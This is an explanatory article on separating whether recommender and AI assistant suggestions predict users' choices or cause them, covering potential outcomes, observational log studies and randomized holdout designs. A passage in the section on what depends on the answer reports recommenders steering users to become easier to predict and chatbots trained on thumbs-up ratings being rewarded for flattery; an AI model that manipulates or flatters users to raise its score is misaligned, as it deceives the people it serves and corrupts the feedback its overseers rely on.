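# Telling whether an AI assistant's suggestions predict user preferences or create them

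## What is the difference between predicting a choice and causing it?

A recommender system is software that ranks films, products or news items for each user, mostly from records of what that user and similar users chose before. An AI assistant does much the same in conversation when it names a restaurant, a laptop or a better opening line for an email. Each option they offer is a suggestion, and the acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that users take up. When a user accepts a suggestion, the system predicted the choice if the user would have made it anyway, and caused it if the user made it because of the suggestion. Statisticians developed methods for separating the two during the twentieth century, and direct marketers later adapted those methods to find out which mailings caused sales.

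In a hypothetical case, an assistant helps many people in one city plan their evenings, and one Friday it has the same trattoria to suggest to all of them. The developer shows the suggestion to a random half of the users and withholds it from the rest. Among users who see the suggestion, 60% book the trattoria, compared with 45% of those who don't. In ordinary operation, the developer would show everyone the suggestion and would have only the 60% figure.

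### Two outcomes for each user

Let Y(1) be what a user, Maria, does if the suggestion appears, and Y(0) what she does if it does not. Each equals 1 if she books the trattoria and 0 if she doesn't. Y(0) is her organic choice. Statisticians call the pair her potential outcomes, and the effect of the suggestion on Maria is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2021) uses the same definition for recommender systems. The effect on one user can only be 1 (the suggestion caused the booking), 0 (it made no difference) or −1 (it prevented the booking).

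If Maria sees the suggestion on Friday and books, the developer knows that her Y(1) is 1 but cannot observe Y(0), which is what she would have done that Friday without the suggestion. Repeating the test a week later does not recover Y(0), because by then she has eaten at the trattoria and may be tired of pasta. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) illustrates it with a person who either takes a drug or goes without, and whose outcome under the other option stays unknown.

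A user's past behavior is a poor substitute for the missing outcome. Rubin and Waterman (2006), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Marketing Interventions Using Propensity Score Methodology*, explain why with two imaginary doctors whom a drug company's sales staff might visit. Doctor A wrote 10 prescriptions for the drug in the last six months and will write 15 in the next six, with or without a visit. Doctor B wrote one and will write five with a visit, but only one without it. If both are visited, Doctor A's prescriptions rise by five and Doctor B's by four, but the visits cause only Doctor B's increase, because a causal effect is the difference between the outcomes with and without a visit over the same six months.

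Since each potential outcome can take two values, there are four kinds of user. Their names come from marketing, and Stochastic Solutions' *Better Targeting with Uplift Modelling* (2018) sets them out in a two-by-two table. Persuadables choose the option only if someone suggests it, sure things choose it either way, and lost causes never choose it. Sleeping dogs choose it only if nobody suggests it, like the diner who planned to go to the trattoria until an app started recommending it.

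According to the same guide, nobody can sort real customers this way, because a company cannot both target and not target one person in the same campaign. Maria saw the suggestion and booked, so she is either a persuadable or a sure thing, but her record doesn't show which. The 60% and 45% figures also don't determine how many users of each type there are, because both of the populations below would produce exactly those figures.

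| Response type | Y(1) | Y(0) | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | 1 | 0 | 15% | 55% |
| Sure things | 1 | 1 | 45% | 5% |
| Lost causes | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Sleeping dogs | 0 | 1 | 0% | 40% |

In Population 1, the suggestion made no difference to 85 of every 100 users. In Population 2, it changed what 95 of every 100 did, but most of the changes cancelled out. Mueller and Pearl (2022) give a similar example in *Personalized Decision Making*, a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. Population 2 is unlikely for a restaurant tip, and it is usually reasonable to assume there are few sleeping dogs (people who would make the choice only if it were not suggested). But the share caused (the proportion of accepters who would not have made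 the choice without the suggestion) depends on that assumption.

### What random assignment adds

The two percentages yield an average only because the developer picked at random who would see the suggestion. Assistants normally make suggestions to people who seem likely to want them. Suppose this one suggested the trattoria to regulars but not to newcomers, and 80% of regulars booked, compared with 10% of newcomers. That gap of 70 percentage points could exist even if every user ignored the suggestion, since regulars go there more often anyway. Being a regular is a confounder because it influences both who gets the suggestion and who books.

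Rubin and Waterman found this problem in a database of about 250,000 American doctors. Before the visits, the doctors whom sales staff would visit were already writing about 50% more prescriptions than the rest. Rubin and Waterman thought this was probably because the company paid its sales staff based on how much the doctors they visited prescribed, not how much difference the visits made. They compare this to polishing the Ferraris but not the Jeeps, then crediting the polish when the Ferraris win.

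Using a coin toss to decide who sees the suggestion removes the confounding, because regulars end up in both groups in about equal proportion. So do people who dislike pasta and people with any other trait, including traits nobody recorded. The group that doesn't see the suggestion (the holdout) therefore shows roughly what the other group would have done without it.

The average of everybody's Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average Y(1) minus the average Y(0), and the developer can estimate those two averages from different people. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the average causal effect this way, as a summary of a table of potential outcomes, only half of which researchers can observe. In the restaurant case, the average effect is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points, although nobody knows the effect on any single user. The same subtraction within one kind of user, such as newcomers,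 gives the uplift for that kind.

Coin tosses balance the groups only approximately, so the experiment needs many users. With 1,000 users in each group, the estimate would fall within about 4 points of the true effect in 19 experiments out of 20. With 50 in each group, the margin would be about 19 points. That is larger than the effect, so the developer could not rule out that the suggestion had no effect.

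### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

Developers often judge a predictive system by how often its predictions come true, which for suggestions is roughly the acceptance rate. At one extreme, an assistant that forecasts perfectly would suggest the place each user was already going. At the other, an assistant that persuades perfectly would pick a place the user would otherwise never have chosen and talk the user into it. Both would have an acceptance rate of 100%, but the average effect of their suggestions would be zero for the forecaster and 100 percentage points for the persuader. A longer record of acceptances would not help anyone tell them apart.

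*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, expresses this as a sum. Once a model is in use, its error equals the error it would make on people's existing behaviour plus the change in error caused by its influence on that behaviour. The survey calls reducing the first part learning and reducing the second steering. In the sums below, each suggestion counts as a prediction that the user will book, and existing behaviour means behaviour without the suggestion.

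| Assistant | Error on existing behaviour | Change through steering | Error in use | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant case | 55% | −15 points | 40% | 60% |
| Perfect forecaster | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect persuader | 100% | −100 points | 0% | 100% |

The steering column is the average effect with its sign reversed. Ordinary acceptance records contain only the last two columns.

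Between these extremes, ranking recommenders by how often users accept their suggestions can put them in the wrong order of causal effect. Sato prepared partly simulated datasets, based on shopping records and film ratings, that contained both potential outcomes for every user and item, with and without a recommendation, and compared several recommenders on them. In the shopping data, the recommender with the highest purchase rate of the three, 18.7% of recommended items, had the smallest causal effect, 3.0 percentage points. The one with the largest effect, 5.1 points, had the lowest purchase rate, 13.6%. In the film data, users chose 30.8% of the films that one recommender suggested, but its average effect was −18.6 points, so they would have chosen more of those films without the recommendations. These effect sizes probably mean little outside the simulation.

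The underlying problem does occur with real customers, though. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) reports that US Bank used a conventional model to find the 30% of its customers most likely to buy a product after a mailshot. Mailing everyone had been profitable, but mailing only that 30% produced almost no extra sales because the model had found people who would have bought anyway.

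A company could also make its predictions more accurate by pushing people to do what it predicted. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a fictitious ride-sharing platform that wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much each driver will use the app while driving. After making the forecasts, the platform adjusts its notifications to push each driver towards the forecast figure. The insurer then compares the forecasts with the outcomes and finds that they match closely. Shmueli and Tafti argue that platforms have the means and a financial motive to do this, and that a buyer could mistake the result for skill at prediction, but they offer no evidence that any platform does it.

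### A changed choice, a changed preference, a better-informed assistant

The restaurant case concerns one choice on one evening. Over months of use, what people want and what the assistant knows about them may also change. Any of these three changes, in people's choices, in what they want or in what the assistant knows, can happen without the others.

A suggestion changes a choice when it leads someone to depart from their organic choice, the one they would have made without it. For example, a man who likes two sandwich shops equally goes to one because his phone mentions it at noon, when he would otherwise have gone to the other. The next day the phone mentions neither, and he is as likely as before to go to either, so the suggestion changed one lunch without changing his preferences. The app keeps no history, so his choice doesn't affect later suggestions either.

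A preference shift is a change in what a user values that outlasts the suggestion and shows in later unassisted choices or valuations. Suppose a woman is about to book a noodle bar when an assistant suggests it and adds a paragraph on how the cooks pull the noodles by hand. The suggestion doesn't change where she eats, but the paragraph makes her value the craft more, and a month later she would pay more for hand-pulled noodles than if she had never read it. She had switched off the assistant's memory, so it learned nothing about her even though her preferences changed.

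In the remaining case, only the assistant's information changes. A user mentions that he is a vegetarian, so the assistant stops suggesting steakhouses and starts suggesting places he already goes to. He accepts a larger share of its suggestions, but he eats what he would have eaten anyway, and his tastes haven't changed.

If acceptance rises over a year, any mixture of these could be the cause. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a recommender keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that repeated selection does not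 prove a fixed, independent preference, and that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. Some of the 45% who booked the trattoria unprompted may have first heard of it from the assistant in the spring. Y(0) is what they would do without Friday's suggestion, not what they would do if they had never used the assistant.

### What depends on the answer

The difference matters most obviously for billing. An assistant company that charges restaurants per booking would like to bill for all 60 bookings in every hundred suggestions, even though the trattoria gained only 15 extra bookings. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that existing pay-per-action pricing is the closest model for assistants that steer users towards a next step, but that determining whether the assistant caused that step is much harder than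 ordinary advertising attribution. An assistant with a small effect on bookings can still be useful to its users. Someone who would have booked anyway saves ten minutes of searching when the table is ready to book, which a count of bookings doesn't measure.

An accurate and balanced answer can also threaten the user's autonomy if it steers them towards whatever pays the company. Causing a choice is not wrong in itself, since people often ask for suggestions because they don't know where to eat. Even a change in preferences can be welcome. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. They conclude that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from manipulative ones, and that a system would also have to learn which preferences its users want to have. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may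 move people's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. Both proposals require an estimate of what the system caused.

Developers also use clicks, ratings and other reactions to train their systems. If a system has influenced those reactions, training treats the effects of that influence as evidence of what users want. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, and that the same risk arises wherever developers train on human feedback. They tested this in a simulated news service. When they added a training method that runs several copies of a recommender and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best, the simulated users' interests drifted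 earlier, faster and further, although the scoring rule had not changed. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result shows that training can exploit such drift but is little evidence of how easily real people's interests drift.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in production, found that models of users' thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Training on the ratings therefore rewards flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compares thumbs-up rates for conversations in which the assistant Claude might undermine a user's own judgement with the rates for conversations in general, but notes that it lacks data on how the same users would have rated a different reply at the same point.

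## What can usage logs show without an experiment?

Companies that run assistants and recommenders log who used them, what they suggested and what people did next. The quickest way to analyze such a log is to compare people who used the assistant with people who didn't.

### Users compared with non-users

In late 2025, Amazon announced that customers who used its shopping assistant, Rufus, were over 60% more likely to buy something on that shopping trip. A year later, chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts that US customers who use Amazon's Alexa for Shopping assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*).

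Both figures could be accurate even if the assistant had no effect. Suppose half of the people who arrive ready to buy do so, 10% of those who are just browsing buy something, and the assistant changes neither rate. If ready buyers account for 55% of the trips that involve the assistant but only 25% of the others, then 32% of the assistant trips end in a purchase, compared with 20% of the rest. The purchase rate is 60% higher on assistant trips only because more of the people who opened the chat were ready to buy. The larger orders could have a similar explanation, since people have more reason to consult an assistant about a laptop than about batteries.

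The bias could also go the other way. If the assistant mostly attracted undecided people who would otherwise have left without buying, its true effect would be larger than 60%. The comparison alone doesn't show which of these is happening.

Fortune (2025) reported that Jassy expected Amazon's assistant, Rufus, to produce over $10 billion a year in incremental sales, and Modern Retail (2026) gave a later figure of nearly $12 billion. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened without Rufus, so these are claims about cause. According to ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025), the $10 billion figure takes into account a seven-day rolling attribution window. Such windows credit an assistant with purchases that people make within a set time of using it. Some of those people would have bought the same things that week anyway, so the figure's accuracy depends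 on how well Amazon estimated how many would have.

Adjusting for age, past purchases and other recorded traits helps, but a log rarely records how ready someone was to buy. Better methods use cases where people saw different suggestions for reasons unrelated to what they wanted.

### Sudden traffic to a product page

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), Sharma, Hofman and Watts looked for such cases in Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" lists. In their example, a shopper looking at winter gloves clicks on a hat in the list. Someone who needs gloves may well need a hat too, and might have searched for one. They call this a convenience click, because the list saved the shopper a search but didn't cause the visit to the hat's page.

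Their data came from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing between September 2013 and May 2014. Amazon's web addresses showed whether each visitor had clicked on a recommendation or arrived some other way, such as through search. About 30% of visits to product pages came from recommendations, and a simple count of clicks would treat all of those visits as caused by the recommender.

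To find out how many clicks the recommendations had caused, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when a product page suddenly received at least five times its usual traffic, while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed almost flat. A book might get such a surge after its author appears on television. If direct visits to the recommended product are flat, demand for it probably hasn't changed, so any extra clicks on it come from more people seeing the recommendation. Economists call the surge an instrument because it changes how many people see the recommendation without changing how many already want the recommended product.

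Suppose the glove page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 of those visitors click through to the hat. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks, while direct visits to the hat stay the same. The 1,000 extra visits produced 30 extra clicks, so the recommendation causes clicks on 3% of visits. At that rate, it causes about three of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and the other nine shoppers would have found the hat anyway.

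The real data contained 4,774 surges, affecting 4,126 products. In about 90% of the surges, demand for the recommended products was steady enough for the main analysis. The causal click rate was about 3%. At least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have occurred without the recommendations, so the recommendations caused at most a quarter of them, counting page visits rather than purchases. Applied to all recommendation traffic, that share comes to about 8% of visits to product pages. Sharma and colleagues point out that this is close to the result of a randomized experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views by 5–9%.

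The method assumes that people who arrive in a surge respond to recommendations much as ordinary visitors do. If a flash sale brought in bargain hunters who ignored the list, the causal rate would look too low. Sharma and colleagues checked the price histories of 30 products and saw no noticeable change on the day of the surge. But the sample over-represented e-books, popular products, and visitors with a strong interest in the type of product. The lists were also the same for every visitor, so the share could differ for personalized suggestions.

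A year later, in *Split-Door Criterion*, the same team (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) used ordinary days as well as surges. They divided the traffic to each recommended product into clicks on the recommendation and direct visits, then looked for 15-day periods in which direct visits varied independently of visits to the page that recommended the product. Shared demand should not inflate clicks in those periods, so they treated the click rate during them as causal. That rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% across all pairs of products. They estimated that 50–80% of the traffic credited to recommendations would have happened anyway, depending on the product category.

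This approach assumes that any demand affecting both the first page's traffic and the recommendation clicks also shows up in direct visits. That assumption would fail if shoppers who already wanted a hat relied on the recommendation list instead of searching for one. Both estimates also come from the same browsing logs, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement with an estimate from a second dataset would be.

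### Random variation inside a recommender

A company studying its own recommender can also use random variation in what the system shows. Netflix deliberately includes some randomness in its recommendations to learn what people like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses that randomness to separate taste from the effect of recommendations, with data on about two million US users and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025.

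In their model, each user picks one title a day or watches nothing. A title's appeal to a user is a sum:

appeal = taste + recommendation bonus + chance

The model infers a user's taste from what they have watched before. The bonus applies only if the title is among the user's recommendations, and it depends on the title and how prominently the homepage displays it. To estimate the bonus, Zielnicki and colleagues assume that whether a title appeared was effectively random once they account for all the information the recommender used about a user. Netflix can defend this assumption better than an outsider could, because it knows what that information was.

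They also checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. In each group, it showed more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of everything else. When a title became less prominent and lost viewers, the researchers measured how much of the lost viewing went to each other title and how much left Netflix. The model's predictions of these shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shifts.

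Zielnicki and colleagues then asked why people who get a recommendation for a title watch it so much more than an average user who doesn't. The table shows the calculation for an invented title, with numbers chosen to closely match Netflix's average proportions.

| Viewers per 10,000 users | Not recommended | Recommended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Users the system picks | 72 | 130 | 58 |

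The gap to explain is 130 − 10 = 120 viewers, and it has three parts:

- Selection is 72 − 10 = 62. The system picked people who were already more likely to watch the title. Across Netflix, this was 51.3% of the gap.
- Exposure is 8, the effect that the recommendation would have on average users. This was 6.8%.
- Targeting is 58 − 8 = 50, the additional effect on the users the system picked. This was 41.9%.

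Viewings due to selection count as prediction, since those people would have watched the title anyway. The recommendation caused the viewings due to exposure and targeting, which make up 58 of the invented title's 130 viewings, or 45%. The Netflix averages also imply that recommendations caused a little under half.

The model gives a title the same bonus for every user, so the large targeting figure isn't evidence that Netflix finds persuadables. In the table, the recommendation multiplies viewing by about 1.8 in both groups, and the effect is larger among the picked users only because they started from a higher base. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture differences in how responsive users are. The experiment doesn't fill this gap, because it tested how viewing moves between titles, not the three-way split.

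A recommendation can change which title someone watches without changing whether they watch Netflix at all. According to the model, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day would fall by 16% if Netflix replaced its current recommendations with random ones, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it used the kind of algorithm it had in 2015. Much of a recommendation's effect is therefore probably on which title people watch. The Netflix employees on the team disclose a financial stake in the company.

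### Before and after an assistant names a brand

Conversational assistants are harder to study because people often act on a suggestion outside the conversation. Someone who asks ChatGPT about running watches may search Google for Garmin the next day, and Garmin's logs will record the visit as coming from Google.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, worked with a panel of people who had agreed to share their browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For each brand an assistant named, they recorded whether the user searched for it on Google, visited its website or opened a retailer's page for it in the next seven days. They compared this with the same user's behaviour in seven-day periods starting 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer. They call these earlier periods a backward placebo. The comparison assumes that without the answer, the user would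 have behaved as they did in those earlier periods.

In the analysis that included every mention of a brand, visits to the brand's website rose by 2.37 percentage points after the assistant's answer. But visits were already 1.68 points above the baseline in the three days before the answer, which the answer could not have caused. Many of the mentions were of brands that people already used, as when someone asks about a Netflix download, and those customers would have kept visiting the site whatever the assistant wrote.

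Iannelli and Ai therefore focused on people who had no recorded searches for the brand or visits to its pages in the previous week. They also separated recommendations from passing mentions.

| In the next seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise (points) | Rise after a passing mention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited its website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
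| Opened a retailer's page for it | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

People who ask about running watches are probably shopping for one that week and might look up any brand. To test this, Iannelli and Ai looked at similar brands that the same answer had left out. In this comparison, searches rose by 4.4 points for the recommended brands and 0.6 for the omitted ones. For website visits, the figures were 2.7 and 0.3. The difference for retailers' pages was less clear, at 0.8 and 0.3.

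This control doesn't fully answer the objection. Without an assistant, a runner might have searched for watches and looked at several brands, including the one the assistant would have recommended. Interest in the omitted brands could stay flat because the answer drew attention away from them, even if the runner would otherwise have looked at them. Assistants also choose brands to fit the request, so a runner who wants long battery life might have found the same watch in a magazine review.

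Iannelli and Ai concede that they cannot rule out an intention formed around the time of the conversation. If a friend praises Garmin at lunch, that could prompt both the question to the assistant and the later search. Such intentions probably don't explain the whole effect, since the rises were still 3.4, 2.2 and 0.7 points when the assistant brought up the brand unprompted, but they write that only a randomized design could settle the question. They work for Scrunch AI, which provides analyses of how AI answers affect consumers, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They withhold the panel's size as commercially sensitive but publish margins of error. The 4.3-point rise in searches, for example, has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 5.5. They observed page visits, not purchases.

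Iannelli and Ai's follow-up, *Straight to the Product* (2026), is more convincing because it tracks particular products. It covers visits to twenty large online retailers between July and October 2026. Among shoppers who had not been to a store in the past week, 2.07% visited a specific product's page within a day of an answer that named that product at the store, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks. On days when these shoppers opened any product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer. The match fell to 1.5% when Iannelli and Ai swapped in an answer that someone else had received to a similar request about the same store and product category, so product popularity can't account for the result. Shoppers looking up products they had already mentioned can't explain it either, since they had named only 8% of the matching products earlier in the conversation.

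Such a close match is hard to explain unless the answers influenced which pages people opened. Their influence on purchases is less certain, because a shopper might have chosen the same watch after comparing reviews. Iannelli and Ai suggest testing this influence by randomizing which of several suitable products an assistant names. They also found that 89% of store visits after a recommendation showed no sign of the assistant's link, so a retailer that counts only visits through such links would miss most of this traffic.

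### Bots that copy a viewer

Another way to separate a person's taste from a recommender's influence is to run the recommender without the person. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* to test the claim that YouTube leads its viewers towards political extremes. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels.

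For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

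On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the real users had watched. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference to the users' own preferences.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, although a few were still on the homepage after 90. YouTube's system therefore responded fairly quickly when a viewer's behaviour changed.

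The bots show where YouTube's recommendations lead a viewer who always follows them. They don't show what viewers would choose without recommendations, and neither do the real histories, which include videos that people found through YouTube's recommendations. Someone whose interest in far-right channels began with a recommendation years earlier would appear in this study as a person who simply prefers them. The study is good evidence that in early 2023 YouTube's recommendations were not, on average, pulling these viewers further towards the extremes, but it doesn't show how many individual choices the recommendations caused. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected what YouTube recommended.

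### What logs cannot settle

The Amazon and Netflix estimates were possible because something other than users' wishes changed what they saw. An assistant's logs may contain no such variation. If an assistant suggests the same watch every time a runner asks for long battery life, the log has no runners who made that request and didn't see the suggestion.

Conversation also gives an assistant information that researchers find hard to adjust for. Researchers can compare people who asked about the same product or have similar purchase histories, but the assistant responds to a user's exact words, which may reveal that the user has nearly made up their mind.

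The resulting errors can be large. Iannelli and Ai cite field experiments in advertising in which estimates from ordinary data differed from the measured effect by a factor of about ten. Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a particular estimate has a large error.

Logs also don't reliably show where a preference came from. The Netflix model estimates a user's current taste from everything they have watched, including titles they watched because Netflix recommended them, so some of the 51.3% counted as selection could result from earlier recommendations.

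A developer can create the missing comparison for any single suggestion by withholding it from some users at random.

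## How does withholding suggestions measure their effect?

To test the trattoria suggestion, the developer changes what the software does each time it is about to make a suggestion:

1. The software picks the restaurant it would normally suggest, here the trattoria.
2. It records the pick, the user and the time.
3. It makes a random draw, which might give each user a 95% chance of seeing the suggestion and a 5% chance of joining the holdout.
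4. It shows or withholds the suggestion accordingly, and records which it did.
5. For everyone in the record, it counts bookings at the trattoria over the same period, such as the 24 hours after the pick.

The effect is the share of users who booked among those who got the suggestion, minus the share who booked in the holdout.

The developer has to count bookings the same way in both groups. Counting only bookings made through a button under the suggestion would record none in the holdout, where people have no button to press, so the suggestion would appear to have caused every booking. Using the restaurant's own reservation list avoids this problem.

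### Why withheld suggestions need a record

A simpler design switches suggestions off for a random half of users and does not record what they would have seen. If only a fifth of users ask about dinner in a given week, the other four-fifths would not get a dinner suggestion even with suggestions switched on.

| Share who book the trattoria | Suggestions on | Holdout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
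| Users who ask about dinner (20%) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Users who don't ask (80%) | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| All users | 20% | 17% | 3 points |

The 3-point difference is the effect of being assigned to get suggestions, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It measures how much switching the feature on changes bookings across all users. The 15-point difference is the effect on people who get the suggestion. Comparing the 60% with the whole holdout's 17% would be a mistake, because people who ask about dinner are more likely to eat out.

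Without a record of who would have seen the suggestion, the developer can still estimate the 15-point effect by dividing the 3-point difference across all users by the 20% who ask about dinner. This assumes that the assignment doesn't affect people who never get a suggestion. But including users who don't ask about dinner adds random variation. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the developer would need to assign about 2,600 users to each group if it compared everyone, or about 850 if it used the record to compare only those who asked.

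Advertisers faced this problem before assistants existed. A shoe company that withholds its ad from a random group, called the holdout, can find out who saw the ad, but not who in the holdout would have seen it. One solution was to show the holdout a charity's ad instead, then compare the people who saw each ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails on modern ad platforms. The platforms learn who clicks on each ad, so they show the shoe ad to people who like fashion and a charity's ad about rescuing sea turtles to people who like nature. These two audiences would buy different numbers of shoes even if they saw no ads.

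Their alternative works without a charity ad. An ad platform normally runs an instant auction to decide which ad to show. For people in the holdout, it also runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad. If the shoe ad wins the simulation, the platform records a "ghost ad", but the person still sees whichever ad won the real auction.

Websites sometimes reject an ad the platform sends them, and the platform can't tell whether a website would have rejected an ad it never sent. Johnson and colleagues therefore run the simulation for both groups and compare the people in each group for whom it predicted the shoe ad, whether or not the ad appeared. An assistant needs the same precaution if a safety filter can block a suggestion after the software has picked it.

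Johnson and colleagues tested the method at Google in 2014 with an online sports retailer, which was advertising to people who had recently looked at its products. Many such people would buy without seeing an ad. Over two weeks, the simulation predicted that 566,377 users would be shown an ad, 30% of them in the holdout. The ads raised visits to the retailer's site by 17.2% and sales by 10.8%. Analyzing the data without the ghost-ad records gave similar estimates but 6 to 16 times the variance, so that analysis would have needed 6 to 16 times as many users to be as precise.

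Only the first ad that each person saw, or would have seen, was comparable between the groups. The campaign stopped advertising to people once they bought something, so when an ad caused a purchase, it also changed which ads came next. An assistant with a memory would have the same problem. If Maria eats at the trattoria because of a suggestion, the software's next pick for her may differ from what it would have picked had she been in the holdout. The developer should therefore start counting at each user's first recorded pick, and shouldn't compare users by how many picks they accumulate afterwards.

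### What to randomize

The developer can make the random draw once per user or much more often, and the choice determines what the test measures.

| What each draw covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A user, for the whole test | How does having suggestions for weeks or months change what people do? |
| A conversation | How does a suggestion change the outcome of this conversation, given the ones before it? |
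| A single suggestion | What does a suggestion at this moment change in the next minutes or hours? |
| An option | Does putting this restaurant on the list bring it more bookings? |

One trial can randomize more than one kind of unit. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes BariFit, a 120-day program for people who had had weight-loss surgery. The researchers randomly assigned each person once, at the start, to test whether an occasional day off from step goals led people to walk more over the whole four months. They also randomized five times a day whether a person got a suggestion to get moving, to test whether the suggestion had an immediate effect.

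In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), Louie, Converse and colleagues randomized by conversation. In a graduate psychotherapy course, 25 students practiced on patients simulated by a language model. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review exercises, a median of seven times per student over five weeks. Students rated an exercise that combined AI feedback with reflection on particular lines 1.29 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than one with no feedback and only general questions (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). However, they gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions, and may have been more likely to rate exercises they liked. Students also used fewer strong questions in the practice session that followed the top-rated exercise. Effects can therefore carry over between conversations, which makes it harder to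 treat each one as a separate experiment.

Trials that randomize each suggestion are common in mobile health research, where they are called micro-randomized trials. HeartSteps, another trial that Qian and colleagues describe, tested an app that encouraged inactive people to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6, and a wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The researchers thought that 15 minutes might not give people time to act, while over a full hour, ordinary walking could obscure the effect of a suggestion to move for a minute or two. The app never sent suggestions to people who were driving or already walking, so the trial can't show what suggestions would do at those times.

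People may not read every suggestion they are sent. In pilot tests, people often left their phones in a bag or coat, so the HeartSteps team expected participants to see only two of every three suggestions. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyzes the trial's data, excludes 10 of the 37 participants because they never interacted with the app. The trial therefore measures the effect of sending a suggestion, which is probably smaller than the effect of reading one.

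*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) points out that the result also depends on how often the trial sends suggestions. A suggestion that works when people get three a day may not work when they get ten, because people stop noticing frequent notifications. An immediate effect may also disappear over a longer period. Qian and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a walk after a suggestion and then walks less later.

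Randomizing repeatedly for each person can produce a lot of data from few people. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a trial of patients with high blood pressure, the software decided at random 187,517 times whether to send a notification. Notifications about activity raised the number of steps in the next hour by an estimated 1%, with a 95% interval from a 2% fall to a 4% rise. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a large average effect.

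Sato combines the lists from two recommenders and shows each user ten items drawn at random from the combined list. The estimated effect of each recommender is the purchase rate of its items that were shown, minus the purchase rate of its items that weren't. Each user provides data for both sides of the comparison, so someone who buys a lot doesn't distort it. In Sato's simulation with shopping data, an ordinary test that gave each recommender its own group of users needed about 30 times as many users to be equally reliable.

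This efficiency depends on the options not competing with each other. Maria will eat only one dinner on Friday. If her list includes a trattoria but leaves off a bistro, and this leads her to book the trattoria instead of the bistro, the trattoria gains one booking and the bistro loses one. The difference between their bookings changes by two, although the list moved only one booking.

### What the holdout gets instead

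The developer could also give the holdout a different suggestion instead of none, but this changes what the comparison measures. In the hypothetical figures below, 60% of users who get the trattoria suggestion book the trattoria, as before.

| Baseline condition | Holdout users who book the trattoria | Effect | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 45% | 15 points | Suggesting the trattoria rather than staying silent |
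| A random restaurant | 43% | 17 points | Suggesting the trattoria rather than an arbitrary place |
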